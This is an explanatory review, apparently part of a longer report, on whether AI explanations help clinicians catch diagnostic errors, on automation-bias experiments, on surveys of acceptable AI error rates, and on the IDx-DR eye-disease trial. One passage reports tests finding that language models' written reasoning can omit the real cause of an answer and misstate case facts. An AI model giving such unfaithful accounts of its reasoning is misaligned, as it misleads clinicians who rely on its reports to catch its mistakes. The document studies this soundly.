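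Expert ratings of an explanation don't measure whether it helps clinicians catch mistakes. In a study by Xu, Hu and colleagues, three dermatologists rated explanations on how well they fitted the photograph and how much they would support a diagnosis. The dermatologists' agreement with each other was only fair to moderate. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the explanations matched the model's calculations.

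### The case against post hoc explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that even an accurate heat map shows only where a model found something, not what it found. A bright patch over the lung of a patient with pneumonia may contain fluid in the air spaces, but also blood vessels, the edge of the heart and the texture of the image. The doctor has to guess which of these the model used, and will tend to assume it was the one a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues concluded that explanations can help developers find faults but cannot reassure a doctor about an individual output, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

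Cynthia Rudin made a more general objection in 2019. If an explanation always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and its reader does not know which ones. Afroogh, Ahmed and many co-authors, including Ghassemi, make the same point in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). They define explainable AI as using an explaining model that is either unfaithful to the original or of unknown faithfulness. They want experts to certify systems by checking their predictions against real outcomes.

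Rudin instead proposes using models that people can read from the start. The National Early Warning Score is already such a model. Her group has also built networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples and calculate the answer from the matches.

Some newer systems partly answer Ghassemi's objection by giving reasons in doctors' own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes one. Fourteen dermatologists marked recognised signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on 3,611 images. The system learned to detect each sign and diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two. It names the signs it finds and outlines them on the image, so a doctor knows what to look for. How the network detects each sign is still opaque, but the step from signs to diagnosis is as simple as Rudin would want.

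People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model, which is a problem for Rudin's alternative as well. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors as evidence that explanations can make errors harder to detect. In that study, people who could see all the workings of a simple apartment-pricing model were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who could not. The task was not medical, but the result suggests that hospitals should test readable models with their users too.

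### Tests of written reasoning

Researchers test a language model's written reasoning in a similar way, by changing the question and observing how the answer and the reasons change. The tests described earlier added misleading hints to exam questions or edited their medical details. They showed that written reasoning can leave out the cause of an answer and misstate the facts of the case.

Faithfulness may depend on how hard the problem is. *The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary from a Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory, distinguishes steps that a model needs to solve a problem from steps it writes only because training taught it to. A model that recognises an obvious abnormality immediately does not need to write anything first. Exam questions may be similar, since models answer most of them correctly and could often do so from memory. If this is right, the reasoning could be more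 faithful on a long, unusual case than on an exam question, but the exam results can't confirm that.

### What an experiment has to measure

An explanation works as a check if clinicians who see it accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones. Average accuracy does not measure this. Suppose a model for a yes-or-no diagnosis is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They gain eight correct answers and lose two. Their accuracy rises by six points, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model's accuracy fell to 40% at another hospital, the same explanation would lower the clinicians' accuracy by two points.

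Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. An experiment can measure these two effects separately only if it deliberately includes wrong advice and compares clinicians who see the explanation with clinicians who see the same advice without it.

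### Biased advice with and without heat maps

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician saw up to nine written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

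Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the AI predictions and 231 to see the predictions without them.

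| Model | Heat map | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The quality of the advice mattered far more than the explanation. Replacing the standard model with a biased one lowered clinicians' performance by about 14 points, with or without heat maps. Adding a heat map raised it by 1.5 points with the standard model and about 2 with a biased one. The gain with a biased model was not statistically significant, and its interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. So the heat maps may have done nothing to reduce the harm from biased advice, or they may have prevented more than half of it.

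The heat maps gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the models' bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted the bones, which become less dense with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions. The explanation therefore failed as a check, even though it correctly showed that the model was relying on an irrelevant feature.

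Because the cases were written, participants could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a real colleague, and three cases gave them little time to learn how a model behaved. On a ward they would have more ways to catch an error but also more interruptions. They were also relatively young, with a median age of 34. The experiment gives good evidence that heat maps do not reliably help clinicians notice a bad model, but the loss in real care could be larger or smaller.

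### Explanations in fluent prose

Xu, Hu and colleagues compared heat maps with other explanations. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from ordinary moles in photographs. All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for a different model's prediction, so its text could not be a record of how that model had worked.

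Each person judged 12 images, and the AI judged 10 of them correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's advice.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

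The written explanation raised average accuracy more than any other display, but it also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the advice was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, people would do better with the text whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. They would benefit by following the AI more often, not by judging it better. Low-quality text was also more persuasive than low-quality heat maps or similar images when the AI was right.

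In one example of how the text misled people, the model wrongly called an ordinary mole melanoma. GPT-4V then wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a recognised warning sign. The mole was somewhat irregular, so a person without training would have had little reason to object.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming skin diseases without a list of choices. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by about 21 points. Doctors who saw written explanations benefited even when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues describe as resilience. However, the doctors got few answers right without AI, so there were few that wrong advice could change for the worse. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the doctors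 did best with the prediction alone, so explanations added nothing to their average accuracy.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested written and visual explanations with clinicians in a simulated decision-support system, and it also found written explanations riskier for experts. It avoided Xu and colleagues' problem of comparing different tasks. Written explanations alone led to severe over-reliance, but they could help when combined with heat maps. One strong predictor of an explanation's usefulness was whether its correctness matched that of the advice, since bad advice is easier to reject when the reason given for it is visibly bad.

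### Advice that the outcomes contradict

Clinicians without a useful explanation might still discover a model's faults from experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician read the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

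The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was therefore 50 for both. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

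On average, the physicians judged the drug's effect in the less sensitive group almost exactly right. They overrated it in the other group, where they had left only about three of 30 patients untreated for comparison. Because they had followed the labels, they had too little evidence to question them. Following the labels would also have harmed real patients, since about five more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would have recovered if the physicians had treated both groups at the higher rate.

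In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. In the "less sensitive" group, they treated about 11 patients on average and left 19 untreated, which gave them a reasonable comparison, but they still believed the drug was moderately effective.

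Neither experiment compared AI labels with labels from another source. In earlier experiments with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern without attributing the labels to an AI, so the physicians may have been deferring to any official-looking classification. They may also have assumed that someone had already validated the system. If so, it was fairly sensible to follow it at first for an unfamiliar disease, but this does not explain why they misjudged the results afterwards. The artificial task also left out the patient histories and background knowledge that doctors normally use.

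In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not treat patients significantly differently. Kraft and colleagues cite similar research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. A hospital therefore cannot judge the risk of automation bias by asking its staff how much they trust a system. It also should not expect individual doctors to notice from their own patients that a model has stopped working. Someone has to collect outcomes for all patients, including those whom doctors treated against the model's advice.

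### A record of similar cases

Clinicians may make better decisions if they are told how an AI performed on similar past cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy, the usual approach, did not improve their decisions. Their decisions improved when they were told how it had performed on past cases resembling the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, although they did not report understanding the system any better.

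This result is encouraging for the validation view, because an error rate helped participants, not an explanation. Knowing that a system is 90% accurate overall gives a clinician the same reason to accept every output, while knowing that it is 60% accurate on cases like the current one gives them a reason to look again. However, Gurney and colleagues do not describe the 272 participants as physicians, so the result needs to be repeated in a clinic.

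Similar cases are also scarce, like the subgroups discussed earlier. If the AI was right in 16 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could be from 58% to 92%. Someone must also decide what counts as similar. A record based on age and sex would have shown clinicians that a model was wrong about everyone over 80, but it might not have shown them that a model failed on X-rays from a particular scanner.

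### Studies in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recent trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that has had attention as evidence in favour of explanations. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

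When the marked advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, this would mean an accuracy of about 88%. The comparison does not show that the marks helped anyone catch an error, because it covers only cases where the advice was right. It also combines the effect of the marks with the effect of the advice. Clinicians rated the marked predictions slightly more useful than the plain ones.

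The trial also found that ignoring correct advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did, which suggests that relying too little on AI can harm patients too. Part of the difference may arise because correct advice was four times as common as wrong advice, so clinicians had more chances to ignore it.

Kraft and colleagues' sleep study compared explained and unexplained AI help more directly. Eight professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in about 12 hours of recordings each. They worked alone, with the AI's marks only, or with the marks plus attributions, confidence scores and the model's decision threshold. They received the AI's help either from the start or as a review after doing their own scoring. When the help came as a review, median performance on individual events was about 30% better with the explanations than without them. This explained review also took longer,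 and most participants preferred help from the start.

Eight participants are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the design can't separate the effect of the attributions from that of the confidence scores. Participants who accepted more of the AI's marks would also tend to score better, because one of the standards for measuring performance was the clinical standard that the AI had learned from. Still, the task was the participants' ordinary work, and they could inspect the original signal before accepting a mark.

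In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), explanations improved decisions about which patients to refer for surgery, but the AI alone did better than people using it. When a model is better than its users, an explanation can help simply by making them more likely to follow the model. Kraft and colleagues cite earlier research that found explanations beneficial only when the AI outperformed people working alone. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found gains for less specialised doctors when the advice was correct. These gains are worth having, but explanations that produce them do not necessarily protect against the model's mistakes.

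Research outside medicine also casts doubt on whether explanations help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with four kinds of AI support. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference. People accepted right predictions much more often than they recovered from wrong ones.

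### When an explanation works as a check

Explanations seem most likely to expose errors when they lead a clinician to evidence that does not depend on the model. For example, if a model outlines a suspected bleed, the radiologist can look at the tissue inside the outline. If it gives fever an attribution score of +10, checking the patient's temperature can confirm the fever but not whether it justifies the risk estimate. The clinician also needs enough skill to judge the evidence. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a warning from the dermatology study's lead author that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

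The timing of the AI's suggestion also matters. In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the suggestion before forming their own opinion did worse when the suggestion was wrong. The sleep scorers who gained most from explanations had finished their own scoring first. Recording a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output would take clinicians some time, but it would give them something to compare the output with. This may not be practical in an emergency or when the software is mainly meant to save time.

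Explanations can help clinicians catch mistakes only if clinicians look at them. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 29 participants could open explanations on request. Nearly half opened none, and only four opened more than half of the explanations. Those who opened any spent about four seconds on each, probably because they were under time pressure.

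Several other studies found that explanations made clinicians more confident, but didn't show that clinicians caught more errors. In the melanoma study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with AI predictions alone, and then with explanations added. The explanations increased their confidence and their trust in the system. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians also became more confident when a system explained its recommendations for treating sepsis.

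*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a system that displayed changes in risk over time, the factors behind them and a written recommendation. Their confidence rose and their mental workload fell, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians used the explanations to challenge the model, while junior ones used them mainly to organise their own analysis. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy. More confidence at the same accuracy is not obviously an improvement, since a confident clinician has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

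A hospital can find out which effect an explanation has by adding known errors to a set of past cases and counting how many of the errors clinicians accept with and without the explanation. This requires more data than most of the studies above collected. If clinicians accept 50% of wrong outputs without an explanation, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% needs about 390 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. Forty clinicians per group could provide these by judging ten errors each. In practice the hospital would need somewhat more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The clinicians would also have to judge a larger number of correct outputs, to keep the exercise realistic and to show whether the explanation makes them reject good advice.

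## Surveys of the error rates people say they would accept

Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen spent almost a year preparing to use an AI tool that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and local tests gave satisfactory results. On the first day of use, a local expert judged that the tool had misdiagnosed the first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how sceptical the team became and how they then tried to work out what error rate they should accept.

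The tool sorted patients without immediate supervision, although a trained specialist later read every X-ray. A mistake would not threaten anyone's life, but it could lead to an unnecessary MRI scan or keyhole operation. At a meeting in February 2022, the team asked radiology staff, including secretaries and administrators, what error rate they would accept from human readers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The table compares the average answers of the 44 people in the analysis with error rates from earlier tests.

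| | Error rate staff would accept | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.8% | 13% |
| Human readers | 11.3% | 10% to 14% |

If the hospital had adopted 6.8% as its limit, it would have had to reject the tool and go back to human readers who could not meet the limit either. A limit based only on opinion can rule out every available option. Even a perfect tool might have failed to meet this one. Lenskjold and colleagues note that experts disagree about the same knee X-rays, so some measured "errors" may be mistakes by the expert who supplied the answer.

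The first patient's result was also weak evidence against the tool. An error rate of 13% means a mistake on about one patient in eight, and a human reader's rate would have been much the same. The team could not assume the first result would be correct, but they had not agreed beforehand how many errors would be too many.

The researchers excluded one of the poll's 45 respondents, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the average for AI from 6.8% to about 8.4%. Individual answers varied widely, and everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answers about AI. The questions also did not distinguish between missing arthritis and diagnosing it in a healthy knee.

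Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive colleagues more easily because they know and like them. They also point out that most authorised tools cannot learn from their mistakes after release. They conclude that AI does not necessarily need a lower error limit than people, particularly if it helps a short-staffed department. A poll can only measure how large a double standard is, and whether it is justified is a philosophical question discussed earlier.

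### When people know how often clinicians are wrong

People might set strict limits for AI because they don't realise how often clinicians make mistakes. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, because its Swedish survey told people how well clinicians perform before asking what they would accept from AI. In 2025, the researchers posted questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 other adults (31%) replied.

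The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need referral, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, participants gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. The results for chest pain were as follows.

| | Nurse's performance | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
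|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, per 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred unnecessarily, per 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also required AI to outperform humans in the other two tasks, so ignorance of human error cannot fully explain why respondents held AI to a stricter standard. The 69% of the public who did not reply may have had different views.

No test could show that an AI meets the public's limit of zero missed emergencies, since even a test with no misses cannot rule out a small miss rate. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that an AI could avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone ill, which would make it useless. The public evidently did not want that, since they also asked for fewer unnecessary referrals. But because both groups asked for improvement on both counts, their answers do not show how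 many unnecessary referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, which a hospital needs to know to choose a threshold.

Applying these limits could also lead to worse care. Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain, and 100 of them are emergencies. The nurse would miss 16 emergencies and refer 594 other patients unnecessarily. An AI that missed 10 and referred 500 unnecessarily would do better on both counts, but it would not meet the physicians' limits or the public's. A hospital that rejected the AI for that reason and kept its existing service would miss six more emergencies and refer 94 more people unnecessarily.

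The participants might not have wanted that outcome. They were setting a minimum standard for AI, not choosing between two services. Some may have wanted a clear improvement before giving up a conversation with a nurse. Others might have accepted a less accurate AI if it answered immediately and the nurse could not see them for an hour. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* acknowledges that even a modestly accurate AI can be useful if it reduces workload or gives more people access to care.

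### How the limit changes with the task

Specialists also set a high standard for AI in their own field, but they are more flexible about some uses than others. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed dermatologists and trainees in Australia in 2024 and received 122 completed replies, a response rate of 16.2%. Respondents said how an AI's error rate should compare with that of dermatologists, rather than giving a percentage.

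| Minimum standard for AI | To support a dermatologist's diagnosis | For melanoma screening by non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Equal to the best | 30.3% | 23.0% |
| Better than the average | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Equal to the average | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| Equal to the worst | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

For diagnostic support, 52% of respondents wanted AI to match or beat the best dermatologist, a standard nearly all dermatologists would fail. An AI that only matched the average dermatologist could still catch some mistakes a better one makes when tired, but experts have little reason to consult a system that is usually less accurate than they are.

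For screening by non-specialists, only 38% demanded that standard. A lower standard makes sense if the alternative is a health worker with little training in skin cancer, or no screening at all. But it means accepting more errors where the user is less able to notice them. A separate limit on missed melanomas would make a lower overall standard safer, because no specialist would review those cases.

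Partridge and colleagues cite an earlier survey of Australian dermatologists, conducted in 2019, in which 63% wanted AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. The fall to 52% in the later survey may reflect growing familiarity with AI, but both surveys had low response rates and may have attracted different people. In the later survey, three-quarters rated their own knowledge of AI in dermatology as poor or fair, and 41% said they lacked the experience to judge how accurate current tools were. Their answers are better evidence of what they hope for from AI than of what they would do after using a particular tool.

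### Trading accuracy for other benefits

People asked for an acceptable error rate can demand high accuracy without giving anything up. In a conjoint study, participants compare whole packages of features, and researchers estimate how much each feature influenced their choices. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, used this method with people who had macular disease, which damages central vision. The decision was whether eye scans showed active disease that needed more treatment.

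The packages varied in the error rate, the time until the result, whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and whether a second reader checked it. These features could be combined in 54 ways, and participants ranked 13 of them. The researchers calculated a score for each option, with higher scores for more attractive ones.

| Feature | Average scores | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%: 0.86; 10%: 0.07; 20%: −0.93 | 34.4% |
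| Second reader | Human: 0.90; AI: 0.74; none: −1.65 | 33.6% |
| Time for result | One day: 0.20; two days: 0.10; four days: −0.30 | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human: 0.01; AI: −0.01 | 10.9% |

The method assumes that scores can be added together. A first reader with a 5% error rate and no check scores 0.86 − 1.65 = −0.79. One with a 20% error rate and a human check scores −0.93 + 0.90 = −0.03. So on average, respondents preferred a less accurate reader with a human check to a more accurate one without a check. If the error rate describes the first reader alone, this preference is sensible only when the second reader catches at least three-quarters of the mistakes, which would bring 20% down to 5% or less. An AI check can do that only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first.

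Whether a human or an AI read the scan first made almost no difference to the average score. The order of reading still accounted for 10.9% of the importance, possibly because some respondents preferred a human first and others preferred AI, which cancelled out in the average. In written comments, a minority said that people should make decisions about people, and many wanted AI to assist a human who had the final say.

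The importance of a feature also depends on the options offered. Accuracy would probably have mattered less if the choice had been between error rates of 5% and 6% rather than 5% and 20%. Clinton and colleagues chose rates that they considered reasonable based on the literature. They cite as examples the Copenhagen figures of 6.8% and 11.3%, which came from an informal poll at one hospital meeting in a different country from their study.

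Of the 374 people who started the survey, only 181 finished it. They came mainly through a patient charity's newsletter and website, and 7% did not have macular disease. Some found the ranking too difficult. People who could not use the internet could not take part, which is a particular problem in a study of sight loss.

A larger US experiment also found that accuracy mattered most. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (MacKenzie, 2026) reports that adults repeatedly chose between two imaginary medical visits that used AI. They strongly preferred AI that performed at least as well as specialists, and a clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. Official approval and representative training data also made a visit more attractive. Neither MacKenzie's list of features nor Clinton and colleagues' packages included an explanation of the AI's answer,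 so these studies cannot show how much people would value one.

### The demand for explanations

Surveys that ask directly about understanding an AI's results find strong support for it. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies from 445 physicians with experience of intensive care. Of these, 87.1% agreed that the treating physician must always be able to understand an AI's results, and 64% agreed completely. Most were also positive about medical AI in general, so the demand did not come mainly from opponents of it.

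Only 8.3% of the physicians contacted returned the questionnaire. In the final sample, 92% held leadership positions and 79% were over 50, so younger doctors on the wards may think differently. The statement about comprehension was ambiguous. Some physicians may have wanted to know why a model gave a patient a high risk of sepsis, while others may only have wanted a clearly presented result that they could understand. The statement also did not mention any loss of accuracy, so physicians could agree with it without weighing comprehension against accuracy.

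For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries in 2023. They asked patients to choose between an AI with high accuracy and a clearly comprehensible decision path and one with higher accuracy whose path was not comprehensible. Of those who answered, 70.2% chose the comprehensible AI. The share was about 80% in both North and South America and 63% in Asia.

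This is the most direct evidence here that patients would give up some accuracy for understanding, but the question did not specify how much accuracy they would lose. A patient could reasonably choose the comprehensible AI if it found 95 of 100 cancers and the other found 96, but not if it found only 80. Busch and colleagues also used a convenience sample of whichever patients were available and willing, so the percentages do not represent the populations of those countries.

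Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Busch and colleagues cite a US study in which only 42% of patients said they would be uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation. Someone could be comfortable with an unexplained diagnosis but still prefer an explained one.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of US adults called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when it uses AI in their care. A hospital could meet this demand for openness with a notice that doesn't explain how the AI reaches its answers.

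Many people also want a human to check the AI's work. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 3% of US adults were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own and 47% were open to it if a human did a final review. Another 41% did not want AI to make diagnoses at all. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 72.9% wanted physicians to make the final decision with help from AI, even if AI and physicians were about equally accurate. These respondents may have been counting on the physician to catch the AI's mistakes, but the experiments described above suggest that physicians often fail to do so.

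### Whether people want accuracy or explanations more

Most people seem to want both accuracy and an understanding of how the AI works. Among the Australian dermatologists, 91% said that knowing an AI's accuracy and performance was essential or highly important for trusting it. 59.3% were strongly concerned about inaccurate screening or diagnosis, and 56.5% were similarly concerned about not understanding how the AI reached its result. These wishes conflict only when the more accurate system is harder to understand.

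Studies that make people weigh accuracy against explainability have given different results. In a Danish conjoint survey, Ploug (2021) found that the public cared most that physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by explainability and then testing for discrimination. Accuracy was included but did not rank in the top three, whereas it ranked first in the US experiment and the macular disease study. The Danes may have had different priorities, or the survey may have offered a narrower range of accuracy. Like Busch and colleagues' result, the ranking does not show how many additional errors people would accept in return for an explanation.

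Some people may want explanations because they believe a doctor who sees the AI's reasoning will catch more of its mistakes. They might change their minds if they learned that heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased advice. Others may want reasons so that they can take part in the decision, and evidence about accuracy would not change that wish. Researchers could separate these groups by telling half of their respondents that an explanation would not reduce errors, then comparing how many in each half want one.

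### Using survey answers to set a limit

In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026) asked 162 patients at a London hospital network whether AI would make more or fewer errors than doctors. About 36% expected fewer, 29% expected more, and the rest were undecided. Two patients who both say that AI should be "as good as a doctor" may therefore have very different error rates in mind. An error limit based on such answers is hard to interpret unless researchers also ask how often people think doctors make errors, or tell them the measured rate, as the Swedish survey did.

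A survey's answer choices can also determine its result. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* describes a survey, completed by 161 people, that offered five choices for the preferred sensitivity of an AI system, from 80% to 99%. Anyone who thought 75% would be useful for such a hard-to-detect cancer could not say so. An open question avoids this problem, but respondents may give round numbers or demand perfection.

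*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar studies, found that all groups considered high accuracy essential but disagreed about the minimum. Some said that AI should work "flawlessly". Many judged a system by how well it agreed with clinicians' opinions, which would count against it whenever it was right and the clinicians were wrong. Researchers were suspicious of very high accuracy, with some reason, since a model can score well by repeating mistakes in the answers it is tested against.

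Surveys are more useful for finding out which errors people consider worse. In a survey by Busch and colleagues, 46.5% of patients preferred an AI that missed almost nothing but often gave false alarms, 36.3% preferred one that almost never gave false alarms but sometimes missed a diagnosis, and 17.2% preferred one that made both errors about equally often. No single threshold would suit all of them, and measuring the AI more accurately would not settle the disagreement. The proportions might also change with the disease and with what a false alarm leads to.

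A hospital can also learn from a survey that its staff or patients expect a lower error rate than any available system can achieve. If the Copenhagen team had run its poll before introducing the tool, it could have told staff about the 13% error rate and the similar rate among human readers. Some staff might still have objected, but they would have known that the tool was likely to make a mistake within its first few patients.

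Researchers would learn more by asking people to choose between complete services. They might describe a nurse who misses 16 of 100 emergencies and answers after an hour, and an AI that misses 10 and answers immediately. They would also give the number of unnecessary referrals for each and state whether the patient could still speak to a nurse. They could then vary the AI's error rate to find the rate at which people switched services. That rate would still reflect the respondents' values, and the figures would have to come from tests of both services on real patients.

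## Tests on patient cases and clinical trials

Regulators and researchers set their own error limits because they could not wait for the public to agree on one. An early example is IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the FDA's decision.

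### The 2018 eye disease trial

Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. If the pictures were good enough, the software reported whether it had detected more than mild disease. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these images by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers, and their grades were the reference standard.

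IDx, the company that made the software, paid for the trial, and at least one author was affiliated with IDx. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and withheld the images and results from IDx until the trial ended.

For 819 participants, the researchers had both an answer from the software and a grade from the experts.

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
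|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The researchers chose their statistical model and their goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance. Using that model, they estimated sensitivity at 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity at 90.7% (95% interval 88.3% to 92.7%).

The trial's sensitivity figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more patients with the disease, and 101 of the 198 who had it came from this group. They corrected the specificity estimate for this but not the sensitivity estimate. If these patients had more advanced disease that was easier to detect, sensitivity would be somewhat lower in an ordinary clinic. The analysis of 819 people also left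 out 33 whose pictures the software rejected, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would lower sensitivity to 83%, although a clinic could avoid missing them by referring everyone without a usable picture.

The software did worse in clinics than on laboratory images, as did the Google eye system described earlier. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less skilled photographers, less selective recruitment and a stricter reference standard, which used images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's pictures.

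### Who set the limit and what it allowed

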